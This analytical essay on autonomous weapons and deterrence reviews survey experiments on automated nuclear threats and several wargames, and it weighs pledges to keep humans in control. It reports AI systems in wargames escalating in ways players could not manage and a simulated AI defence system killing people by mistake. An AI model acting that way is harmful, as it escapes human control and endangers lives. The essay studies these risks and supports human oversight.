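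Leys gives a reason to take the third row seriously. In one scenario, an American robotic aircraft rams a Chinese drone to protect a crewed fighter over disputed islands. Both governments complain and send more patrols, but neither has a dead pilot to avenge. Leys compares the outcry in the United States when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted response when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. Two incidents involving different countries are weak evidence, though the downing of an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 also ended without war. Leys concludes that autonomy may make crises over disputed territory more frequent but less dangerous.

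Doubt about what a machine did can lower w too. Suppose a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish jet in Turkish airspace, and Russia blames its targeting software, which nobody can check. Leys suggests that the United States, which is bound by treaty to help defend Turkey but doesn't want to fight Russia, could accept the explanation and call for inspections instead of air strikes. Or it might hold Russia responsible whatever the cause, to protect its credibility. Such doubt is awkward for a guarantor, because a challenger could attack deliberately and call it a malfunction.

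Speed may push w the other way. Fighting at machine speed may bring a country either victory or defeat sooner. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which summarises a talk on Horowitz's article of that name, identifies greater speed and reduced human control over choices in battle as two features of autonomous weapons that could affect deterrence. According to *Risky Business*, a page from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Horowitz sees a potentially "large risk" to stability in a crisis from autonomy in conventional forces.

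Horowitz's 2026 article considers how this fear could affect nuclear command. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours may worry that they will have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They may then plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, or authorise officers in advance to launch without them. Haste also makes people rely on intuitive judgements. Altmann and Sauer write that swarms might one day threaten missile submarines or command posts. Even if an attacker doubted that such a strike would work, the possibility would make both sides more nervous.

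In these cases people still decide whether to start a nuclear war, as the thesis holds, but autonomous weapons have changed the conditions in which they decide. The thesis is too reassuring if it implies that the decision is unaffected. It is also wrong about the proposed Korean robots, which would begin a large conventional attack without anyone's approval. They are an exception because of their assigned mission, since the same robots would create an ordinary threat under an ordinary commander.

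For the weapons now in service, autonomy is better described as adding chance. But that chance doesn't amount to brinkmanship, because most of the dangers in the first table are either hidden from the challenger or continue after it complies.

### Threats that put no soldiers at risk

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, reach a different conclusion about credibility, because their argument concerns the cost of fighting and not who controls the weapon. In their model a state that threatens war is willing to fight if

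pv − c > 0

where p is its chance of winning, v the value of what is in dispute and c the cost of war. The target can't see v or c directly, so the threatening state may have to prove its resolve by sinking costs or tying its hands. The more costly the war, the more expensive that signal has to be.

Uncrewed forces can make a strong state's threat against a weak opponent credible by reducing its expected losses in a war. If the strong state has a 90% chance of winning something worth 1, and its losses from the war would be 1, fighting is worth −0.1 and its threat is a bluff. If drones cut those losses to 0.2, fighting is worth 0.7. The target can work this out too, so the strong state may only need to move its drones to the border. Sterbenz and Trager note that the United States lost no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015.

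Remote pilots flew those drones, however, so the figure shows the benefit of keeping people out of the aircraft, not of letting software choose the targets. Leys similarly notes that stealth bombers and remotely controlled drones can already retaliate at little risk to American troops. Autonomy may also reduce the number of operators needed. But a threat that is believable because the state would lose little by carrying it out is an ordinary threat, since it relies on neither an automatic response nor a deliberately created shared risk.

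In a war between equally powerful states, the main harm to each is the damage the other can do at home. If that damage is valued at 20, cutting the cost of sending forces abroad by 0.4 makes no visible difference. Sterbenz and Trager argue that moving cheap robots to the border shows far too little willingness to suffer, and that states will still need signals such as trip wires and a readiness to accept casualties. A small garrison is an effective trip wire because human lives are at stake, so machines can't serve the same purpose. Schelling wrote of American troops abroad that "bluntly, they can die", and Leys quotes the remark to explain why South Korea might object to robots replacing them.

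This is the same effect as in the last row of the arithmetic, where milder reactions to lost robots halve w. A guarantor can avoid it by keeping its soldiers in the garrison when it adds autonomous weapons. Leys thinks this might make the guarantor's commitment slightly more believable, because the force would fight better and the ally would see that it was a priority. Sterbenz and Trager expect a willingness to risk lives to become a stronger signal as fewer missions require that risk.

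Threats that a strong state can carry out with little loss to itself also create problems when they are aimed at weak opponents. The state may press disputes it once thought too minor for war. It also risks little in negotiations, which makes its private assurances less convincing. It may therefore rely more on its reputation for carrying out threats, and fight to protect that reputation. Sterbenz and Trager offer these as predictions from theory and call for data to test them. They also leave open whether autonomy makes unintended war between equals more likely. Swarms might react to each other in unintended ways, as trading programs can, but machines might also make fewer errors than frightened people.

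### Careful militaries and limited autonomy

Horowitz gives arguments both for and against alarm about speed. One argument against it is that militaries want their systems to work, and they test them. Another is that leaders dislike limiting their options in an escalating conflict, so they have strong reasons to keep control of anything that could lead to nuclear use. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its new nuclear bomber, the B-21, and the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop".

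Some automation may make war by mistake less likely. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives a leader more time to check whether the warning is real. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) say more autonomous systems could make nuclear operations more reliable and reduce accidents. But they warn that automation bias and the need to fight at machine speed could increase unintended escalation.

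Horowitz thinks both sides may be right at different times. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much, and the danger is greatest if militaries deploy it then. After some failures, they may trust it too little and miss benefits such as earlier warnings. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. He also expects countries confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, because they have more reason to fear that an attack could disarm them. He stresses that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

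The argument from testing is convincing for a system like Phalanx, which has a narrow task and fast but fairly predictable targets. But Patriot was also a mature defensive system, and its crews still trusted it too much. The argument is weakest for opposing swarms, because an enemy has good reason to do what the testers didn't expect.

If the optimists are right that autonomous weapons will almost never do anything their owners didn't intend, then these weapons add almost no chance of uncontrolled escalation. That undermines the claim that autonomy helps to deter by creating risk. A government also can't persuade its own public that its weapons are safe in a crisis and persuade an opponent that the same weapons might start a war by themselves, if both audiences hear both messages.

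### Promises of human control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about their use. France, Britain and the United States made a joint statement on the subject that year, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia is not among the four countries that Horowitz lists as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions.

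The newest statement goes beyond nuclear weapons but is much less precise. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A longer quotation adds a limit. Bessent said that "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI, should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). About a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

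A promise of this kind restricts automatic retaliation most directly. If opponents believe a government's promise that a person will always decide on nuclear use, they won't believe that a machine will retaliate for it. They will again have to judge what that person would choose. A broad pledge on military AI would also rule out the Korean robots, since a strike on another country's army is surely a major military action.

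The promise weakens threats based on deliberately created risk less than it weakens threats of automatic retaliation. It rules out machines launching by mistake, but leaders can still panic, misread each other or lose control of a limited war. Bessent's wording also seems to allow Phalanx to fire by itself, and perhaps a swarm to shoot down a few drones. If so, local clashes stay automatic while people decide about larger wars, which leaves room for the kind of chance described in the thesis above.

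The word "involved" is also loose, because even a commander who approves an AI system's recommendation after a few seconds is involved in the decision. The American wording of 2022 is stricter, at least for nuclear weapons, because it covers the actions that inform the president as well as those that carry out the order.

Better communication may reduce the risk further. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. Their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Horowitz proposes going further, with an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A government whose drone fired by mistake could then explain itself quickly,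 although he notes that it is hard to prove that a software error was an accident. Such measures make a clash less likely to become a war, which also leaves a guarantor less risk to use as a threat.

None of these promises is a commitment in the strict sense, because a government can break them without any automatic penalty, and its opponents can't see which of its weapons are running without human control. The countries most worried about losing their nuclear forces in a first strike also have the least reason to sign. Still, a promise of human control can weaken the claim that autonomy makes a threat credible. If a government makes that promise and also says its machines will retaliate whatever its leaders want, an opponent has reason to doubt at least one of the two statements.

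## Reading the survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

There is almost no historical data on how people react to automated nuclear threats, so researchers have asked people about hypothetical ones. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz report three survey experiments in Britain, two with members of the public and one with Members of Parliament.

Respondents imagined it was 2030. The war in Ukraine had formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin was still in power, and Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin had publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

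Here the invader threatens the alliance that protects the victim, in order to keep what it has taken. Schwartz and Horowitz think the threat could count as deterrence, because NATO has not yet acted, or as compellence, because Putin wants NATO to abandon a promise it has already made.

In the first study, half of the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that he had announced a completely automated response, in which a computer would make the final decision. Russia's artificial intelligence would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

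Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line (the response probability) and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not (the accident probability). Finally, they said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining NATO in crossing the line.

### Three samples and their answers

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 respondents, all British citizens from the survey platform Prolific. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 respondents. It left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. This made it a harder test, since respondents could think Putin might still stop the launch.

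The third study, in October 2024, used the second study's wording with 117 MPs recruited through the polling company YouGov. Because the sample was so small, Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP both versions, in random order. The baseline figures for MPs come from an earlier version of the article, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), *Out of the Loop*.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
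|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing it. In the second study, support differed between groups in the expected direction, but the difference could have been due to chance.

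Schwartz and Horowitz also expected an automated threat to make people more alarmed about Russia in general, and so more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. In the public studies, it had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed the answers close to their limits.

All the respondents had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. After it, 35% of public respondents in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit nuclear threat, 56% thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3% after the vague warning to 38.5% when Putin threatened nuclear use but kept the decision for himself,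 and automating the threat added only another 0.6 points.

Among MPs, nearly all the gain in credibility came from making the threat explicit, which a government can do without automation. The comparison is imperfect because the vague warning always came first, and some people may change their answers simply because they are asked again. But a government that announces an automated launch system also makes an explicit threat, so an observer could easily attribute the effect of the explicit threat to the automation.

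### Certainty or risk

If respondents had believed the automated threat made retaliation certain, they should have put the chance of nuclear use after a NATO attack close to 100%. If they had seen the threat as deliberately created risk, they should have seen a greater danger that nobody fully controlled but that NATO could reduce by staying out.

The public results fit both accounts, because the response probability and the accident probability rose together. People who think a computer will carry out the threat without hesitation give higher estimates of nuclear use, but so do people who think a computer is more likely to go wrong, and an average can't distinguish between the two groups.

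The size of the two increases is also hard to reconcile with either account. In the earlier calculations, a target responds to the gap between the two probabilities. In the first study, automation raised both by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changed. A respondent who reasoned this way would have had little extra reason to back down, yet strong opposition to crossing the line nearly doubled.

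This may be because the people who saw a greater chance of deliberate use were not the same people who saw a greater chance of an accident, in which case the gap widened for some and narrowed for others. Or respondents may have reacted to the total danger without asking how much of it NATO could avoid. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could itself encourage a target to back down. But their question was about accidents that happen when NATO has not crossed the line, which backing down does not prevent. Their suggestion works only if people also expect fewer accidents once the crisis is over.

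The wording may explain some of the increase in perceived accident risk. Putin's threat concerned the use of missiles or aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, but the computer would respond to a NATO missile launch or to the "deployment of strike aircraft". A careful reader could conclude that the computer might fire when NATO had only moved its planes. A computer with a narrower trigger might have worried people less.

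In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that the belief that nuclear weapons would be used accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line. If so, most of the effect came from something other than credibility. This kind of estimate is fragile, because researchers can randomly assign what people read but not what they come to believe.

The MPs' answers don't directly fit either account. They saw no significant increase in the chance of retaliation or of an accident, but became less willing to cross the line. The gap between their average estimates of the two risks shrank slightly, from 12.2 points to 10.9. They also thought most of the danger would remain if NATO stayed out, since they put the chance of accidental use at about 70% of the chance of use after an attack. By these estimates, Putin's threat gave only weak assurance that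 staying out would prevent nuclear use, whether or not the threat was automated.

### Why MPs might back down anyway

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is uncertainty. An MP might give the same best guess of 39% for both threats but feel much less sure of it when a computer is in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent even if God may not exist, because the consequences of being wrong could be so severe. An MP might similarly accept the limited losses from backing down to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

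This explanation needs the extra assumption that MPs dislike unknown odds as such. In the earlier arithmetic, only the average probability matters, so a firm 39% and a vague "somewhere between 10% and 70%" with the same average should lead to the same choice. Many people do dislike unknown odds, as Ellsberg demonstrated in 1961.

Another possibility is that MPs expected a worse war, not a more likely one. The survey question covered the use of "at least one" nuclear weapon, not the size of the attack respondents expected. After a president fires one weapon, other governments can try to persuade him not to fire a second, but they may not be able to persuade a computer. An MP who thought this way could leave the 39% unchanged and still find the automated threat more frightening. In the terms used earlier, the loss from disaster would go up, so a smaller chance of it would be enough to deter.

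Schwartz and Horowitz's second explanation is that MPs may have thought they could defend a retreat more easily if they could tell voters about an unprecedented machine. Some independent evidence suggests that politicians adjust their views on nuclear weapons to public opinion. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Herzog (2025) describes a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American officials that varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike. High public support made participants notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an opponent that had none. But public opinion might affect politicians differently when they are deciding whether to abandon an ally rather than whether to attack.

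If the political explanation is right, automation helps the threatener by giving the other side an excuse to back down. This would be useful in a crisis, but it has little to do with whether anyone believes the machine will fire. It also depends on voters accepting the excuse. In the second public study, the automated threat did not significantly reduce support for crossing the line, so MPs who used the excuse might have persuaded fewer people than they hoped.

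MPs also differed from the public in seeing no significant increase in accident risk. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may be more confident that a country would test such a system before using it. But in a survey of 85 experts by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, a large majority thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

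### A confirmed machine that MPs still doubted

The automated version described a nearly ideal commitment. Putin had announced the system, two countries' intelligence agencies had confirmed it, and it was switched on. A respondent who accepted all this and trusted the sensors should have expected a nuclear launch almost every time, but the average MP put the chance at 39%.

MPs therefore saw a response as uncertain even with a confirmed machine, and almost equally likely if Putin made the decision himself. If a real machine would work 90% of the time, the earlier formula for partial belief translates the extra 0.6 points into only about a 1% belief that the response was truly automatic.

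That figure shouldn't be taken literally. Some MPs may have believed the machine existed but expected it to fail. Others may have assumed that people could override it, since their version did not say that the computer's decision was final. An MP who had just written 40% for one threat may also have written 40% for the other to seem consistent. But MPs were clearly far from certain that the machine would respond, even though the scenario gave them better evidence than a real government would probably have.

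Everyone who read about the machine also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it, so the experiments don't show how people would respond without that evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design to compare both threats in a strong form, and they leave the effect of doubt to future research. In their August 2026 essay, they nevertheless cite the results to support their view that partial belief can be enough. The MPs' answers are consistent with that view, since the MPs became more cautious without finding the threat more believable. But no group read a weaker or contested claim, so the surveys don't show how quickly the effect fades as doubt grows.

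The experiments also don't show how bluffing would affect a government's credibility over time. The essay predicts that a government caught lying about automation will face more suspicion the next time it makes such a claim, while an honest announcement may make later ones more credible. Testing this would require showing respondents several crises in a row.

### How much weight the results can bear

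The result for MPs depends on very few people. A difference of 9 percentage points among 117 is a net change of ten or eleven MPs. On the seven-point scale from support to opposition, the average moved by 0.18, equivalent to about 21 MPs each moving one step. Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about 0.02 for the 9-point difference, so a difference that large would be unlikely if automation had no effect. In the 2025 version, the p-value for the seven-point scale is about 0.04, and according to the table, the tests check whether each difference is greater than zero. If that means they are one-sided, a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

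The MPs also answered three main questions about the two threats. Even if automation had no effect on any answer, three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one statistically significant result about 14% of the time. The MP finding is more persuasive because the first public study found a result in the same direction, but the second study supports it only weakly.

Showing each MP both versions makes better use of a small sample, because each person serves as their own comparison. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which such designs gave similar results to designs that show each person only one version, with standard errors 20% to 58% lower. Respondents who see both versions might guess what the researchers want and provide it, but if MPs had been doing that, they would probably have raised their estimates of nuclear use too. A more likely problem is that MPs wanted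 their answers to be consistent, which would have hidden differences between the versions rather than creating them.

MPs also would not make this decision. A prime minister would, with intelligence briefings, military advice and calls from allies, and knowing that a mistake could kill millions of people. Schwartz and Horowitz defend the use of public samples by citing Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, in which elites nearly always responded in the same direction as the public. Their own results give less support for using public samples, since automation changed the public's estimates of nuclear use but not those of MPs.

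The Estonian case could make automation look better or worse than it would elsewhere. NATO's promise to defend Estonia, Britain's own nuclear weapons and Russia's record of unfulfilled nuclear threats all make people less likely to give way. But Russia has used a semi-automatic launch system before and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which makes an extreme threat from Moscow easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz think these features roughly balance. People might respond very differently to the same announcement from France or India.

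In their essay, Schwartz and Horowitz call changes of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest and say automation is far from a panacea for a government that wants to coerce others. They put the increase in the public's belief that nuclear weapons would be used at over 13 points, slightly more than the 12.3 in their article's first study. In the article, they add that the MPs' unchanged estimates make the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

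They nevertheless want governments to prepare. They propose that states threaten sanctions against anyone who builds an automated launch system, negotiate a treaty against such systems and write it into domestic law, and use wargames to plan how NATO would respond to an automated threat. These precautions make sense even if the effect is small. A government that is losing a war might try automation because it hoped the threat would work, whatever the average MP would have done.

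### Other experiments on autonomy and resolve

Other researchers have run experiments on parts of the problem, mostly with conventional weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone respondents thought the weapons were compared with those under human control. An experiment can therefore vary accident risk by itself and observe a response. But the respondents judged whether such weapons were acceptable, not whether to defy a country that had them, and someone who finds a weapon unacceptable may fear it all the more.

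Respondents' nationality and the choice of enemy may also affect responses. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a cross-national experiment motivated by the concern that earlier studies had surveyed almost only Americans and often used "terrorist" targets, which may have inflated approval. The British nuclear experiments avoid the problem of terrorist targets because the threat comes from a state, but their respondents also come from only one country.

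Two other lines of research ask how militaries and policy professionals respond to AI. Samotin (2026) uses a survey experiment to test theories about whether militaries tend to trust AI recommendations too much, and notes that there is still little evidence about how they interact with AI. The political scientist Christopher Whyte studied novelty more directly. According to the VCU Wilder School, he ran two large experimental simulations of a crisis with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had AI that supported their decisions, and some faced a crisis in which AI had the authority to decide. This kind of comparison can help separate the effect of an unfamiliar adviser from that of an unfamiliar decision-maker. But it concerns AI on one's own side, whereas the British MPs were reacting to an enemy's.

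The evidence on drones concerns a different number in the earlier arithmetic, the chance that a clash turns into a war. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) placed national security professionals in crises where the other side had shot down either a drone or an aircraft with a crew, then checked the findings with a survey experiment. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones allow restraint that is not possible when people are aboard. This is better evidence than the handful of real incidents described earlier that losing a machine provokes a milder reaction, but it concerns the absence of a crew, not software that chooses its own targets.

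*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) develops the argument into a broader account of drones and international security. In a review published by the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, the reviewer objects that the book's evidence covers one incident at a time while its policy advice is about whole conflicts. If drones make incidents more frequent but each one less likely to escalate, total violence could still rise. The British surveys have a similar limitation because respondents considered one decision in one crisis, so their answers can't show what would happen if automated threats became common.

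### Varying certainty and accident risk separately

A better test would tell respondents what the two probabilities are instead of letting automation change both at once. Suppose researchers kept the Estonian scenario and randomly gave each person one of four versions:

| Version | Chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | Chance of nuclear use if NATO stays out | Danger NATO can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
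| A | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| B | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| C | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| D | 70% | 35% | 35 points |

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of a more certain response, and comparing A with C isolates the effect of accident risk. If people reason as in the earlier calculations, they should be more willing to intervene in C than in A, because staying out hardly makes them safer. If fear of accidents makes people cautious, they should be less willing. D raises both probabilities, roughly as automation did in the first public study, but leaves the avoidable danger the same as in A. If people back down much more in D than in A, they are reacting to the total danger.

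Each version would come in two forms. In one, a computer launches the weapon and nobody can override it. In the other, the danger comes from tired officers, confused orders and forces on high alert, which is manufactured risk in Schelling's sense. Because the probabilities are the same in both forms, someone who cares only about the odds should respond to both in the same way. If people still back down more when they face the computer, the cause must be something else about the machine, such as its novelty or the impossibility of bargaining with it.

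Stating exact odds would remove the uncertainty that Schwartz and Horowitz think influenced the MPs. Another group could therefore read that experts put the chance of nuclear use after a NATO attack somewhere between 10% and 70%, with 40% as their best guess. The uncertainty explanation would gain support if this group backed down more often than the group given a firm 40%. Researchers could test the political explanation by asking respondents how easily they could defend each decision to voters. They could test whether the possibility of a worse war mattered by asking how many weapons respondents expected Russia to fire.

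A separate comparison should test how the possibility of a bluff affects respondents. Some would read only that Putin claims to have an automated system, others that intelligence agencies think he probably has one, and others that the agencies have confirmed it. These respondents should not be given fixed odds, because the comparison is meant to measure how much the claim itself changes their estimates.

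The main obstacle is sample size. Researchers would need roughly 460 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference between them. That is feasible with the public, but the House of Commons has only 650 members. A study of MPs would have to show each of them several versions again, or concentrate on the most important comparison, between A and D.

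## Reading the wargames in which autonomy served as a signal

The British surveys asked people to react once to a threat that somebody else had written. Wargame players act as governments or their advisers, choose moves and deal with the consequences, so a game can show whether anyone would choose to use autonomy as a threat. Players did so in at least one game, which *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, drew on when RAND published it in 2020.

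### Autonomy settings in RAND's game

The game imagined a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Wong said in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. In this game they did, and the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage.

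During the conflict, players found a diplomatic use for autonomy beyond fighting faster. They put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment.

Wong and her colleagues had also wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring. But the fighting eventually killed people, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This fits the earlier evidence that governments react more mildly to losing machines. It also shows that this evidence is only partly reassuring, because a clash that starts between machines may go on to kill people.

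RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. These findings are in tension, but both can be true if an ally still feels protected by a force of robots while an enemy is less afraid of attacking that force. If so, Leys's worry that South Korea would feel abandoned is too strong, but the argument that a trip wire needs human lives at stake still holds. RAND words both findings cautiously, and one game is not enough evidence to settle either.

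### A promise or a shared risk

A player who switches a weapon to full autonomy could be promising a certain response or raising a shared risk.

RAND's words, resolve and commitment, sound more like a promise. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, draws on the RAND report and takes the switch in that sense. Openly putting a weapon into autonomous mode can show determination, he writes, because it takes the decision out of human hands if the opponent crosses a programmed red line. His example is a naval blockade by autonomous weapons that attack any foreign vessel coming within a set distance. He classifies it by whether the weapons are reliable and whether the opponent has understood the warning:

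| | Opponent understands the warning | Opponent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons respond predictably** | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| **Weapons do not respond predictably** | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable case. His brinkmanship case resembles deliberately created risk because neither side knows what the blockade will do. But in Schelling's example, the owner of the roulette box shows it to the enemy and states the odds, whereas Sacks's defender has failed to communicate its message and so gains little leverage.

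The RAND game does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. The players apparently meant to promise a firm response, but the game also produced escalation that nobody had chosen. They may have created a shared risk without intending to, and so without weighing it.

The switch may also weaken assurance. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those of de-escalation. If the challenger complies by turning its ships back but the guarantor's software doesn't recognise the retreat, the ships are still not safe. The switch may then raise the probability of an accident about as much as the probability of a response.

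Whoever switched the weapons to autonomous fire can usually switch them back. The setting therefore commits the owner during the few seconds of an engagement, but a crisis lasting two weeks leaves time to reverse it, and a patient challenger can wait for the owner to reconsider.

Michael Horowitz has imagined the Cuban blockade of 1962 with autonomous weapons, as Keating (2026) recounts in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. If Kennedy could have convinced Moscow that his ships would fire on any blockade runner without waiting for orders, his threat might have been more believable. But he would have had to trust the software not to misread an ambiguous incident.

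It is harder to say whether the opponents in RAND's game read the signal as intended. RAND's main findings cover what the senders wanted to convey and include no case of an opponent who understood the message and gave way. Outside a game, the opponent may be unable to see the weapons' autonomy setting, so the owner has to announce the change and hope to be believed. An opponent who believes the announcement might still take it as preparation for an attack, since a government about to attack would also want its weapons to fire quickly.

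### Experts asked to let a weapon fire

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a larger game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team played senior American officials advising the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026. Small boats from China's maritime militia were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group, and one had fired on a helicopter. The teams were briefed that existing crewed defences could not respond quickly enough.

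The commander wanted permission to use a new AI system that linked the defences of all the ships. It could operate with a human approving each shot or fully autonomously, and full autonomy would make it 25–30% more effective in combat. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

The teams could select any of seven orders. One put the defences on automatic fire, another let the AI choose targets while a person decided whether to fire, and a third left both decisions to people. The other four ranged from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied what the teams read about the system's accuracy and the crew's training. Teams read that the system assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and that the crew had either only basic training or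 thorough training in realistic conditions.

Neither accuracy nor training had a significant effect on the teams' choices. This is surprising, because a system that misjudges up to 30% of threats is more dangerous than one that misjudges 5% or fewer. But if the teams were divided evenly, each comparison had 24 teams on each side, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

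In the second move, the president had used the system regardless of the team's recommendation. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer connected to it opened fire on militia boats and killed many aboard. Even a very accurate system could make such a mistake. If it classified 300 incidents independently with 99% accuracy, it would have about a 95% chance of making at least one error, though not every error would lead to a shot.

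The teams then chose a response. In one version, China called for calm, its boats withdrew and American intelligence saw no new deployments. In the other, China claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and intelligence reported that Xi Jinping thought the time was right for reunification. The teams chose differently in the two versions, so the American response to the deaths the machine had caused depended at least partly on how China behaved afterwards. That supports the earlier distinction between a clash and a war.

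Teams that chose aggressive orders in the first move chose aggressive actions in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that started with de-escalatory orders. These figures are less alarming than they look, because Lamparth and colleagues counted gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive. They acknowledge that this classification is subjective.

They also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate the teams. The models matched the human frequencies on 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions, though this result is now mainly of historical interest.

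Keating played the Chinese side of a similar game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in the autumn of 2025. The players were congressional-style staffers and China specialists in a Washington conference room, and their AI system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Keating's team turned it on but required a human order before it fired. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel. All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

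If experienced people are this reluctant, an opponent has some reason to doubt a government's claim to have given its weapons full autonomy. RAND's players were less reluctant, but they were already in a conflict and looking for ways to show resolve, while the Hoover players were advising a president on a system that nobody had used in a crisis.

Neither Hoover game shows how an opponent reads an autonomy setting. In the 2024 study, a script supplied China's response. The setting would also be a poor signal even if China could see it, because it was mainly a way to protect ships. A government that would switch to automatic fire anyway, for the extra 25–30%, reveals little about its resolve by doing so. Because the weapon misfired regardless of what the players recommended, these games can't show whether human control would have prevented the accident.

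### Facing a rival whose algorithms are unknown

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines how people respond to what they know about a rival's AI. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple.

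Everyone received the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew only that Purple had such systems. Purple followed a script that became more violent in each of three rounds. It first pressured the ally, then launched limited missile strikes that killed four of Green's advisers, and finally carried out widespread conventional attacks on both countries and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

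Most comparisons between players who knew the extent of Purple's AI and players who did not showed no significant difference. Both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The exception was in the third round, when the uninformed players chose a stronger conventional response. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", partly to make up for what they didn't know. The informed players preferred limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out.

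This result counts against the hope that a mysterious AI will make opponents cautious, but it is fragile. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, twice as many as in the MPs' survey, and six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant-looking result by luck.

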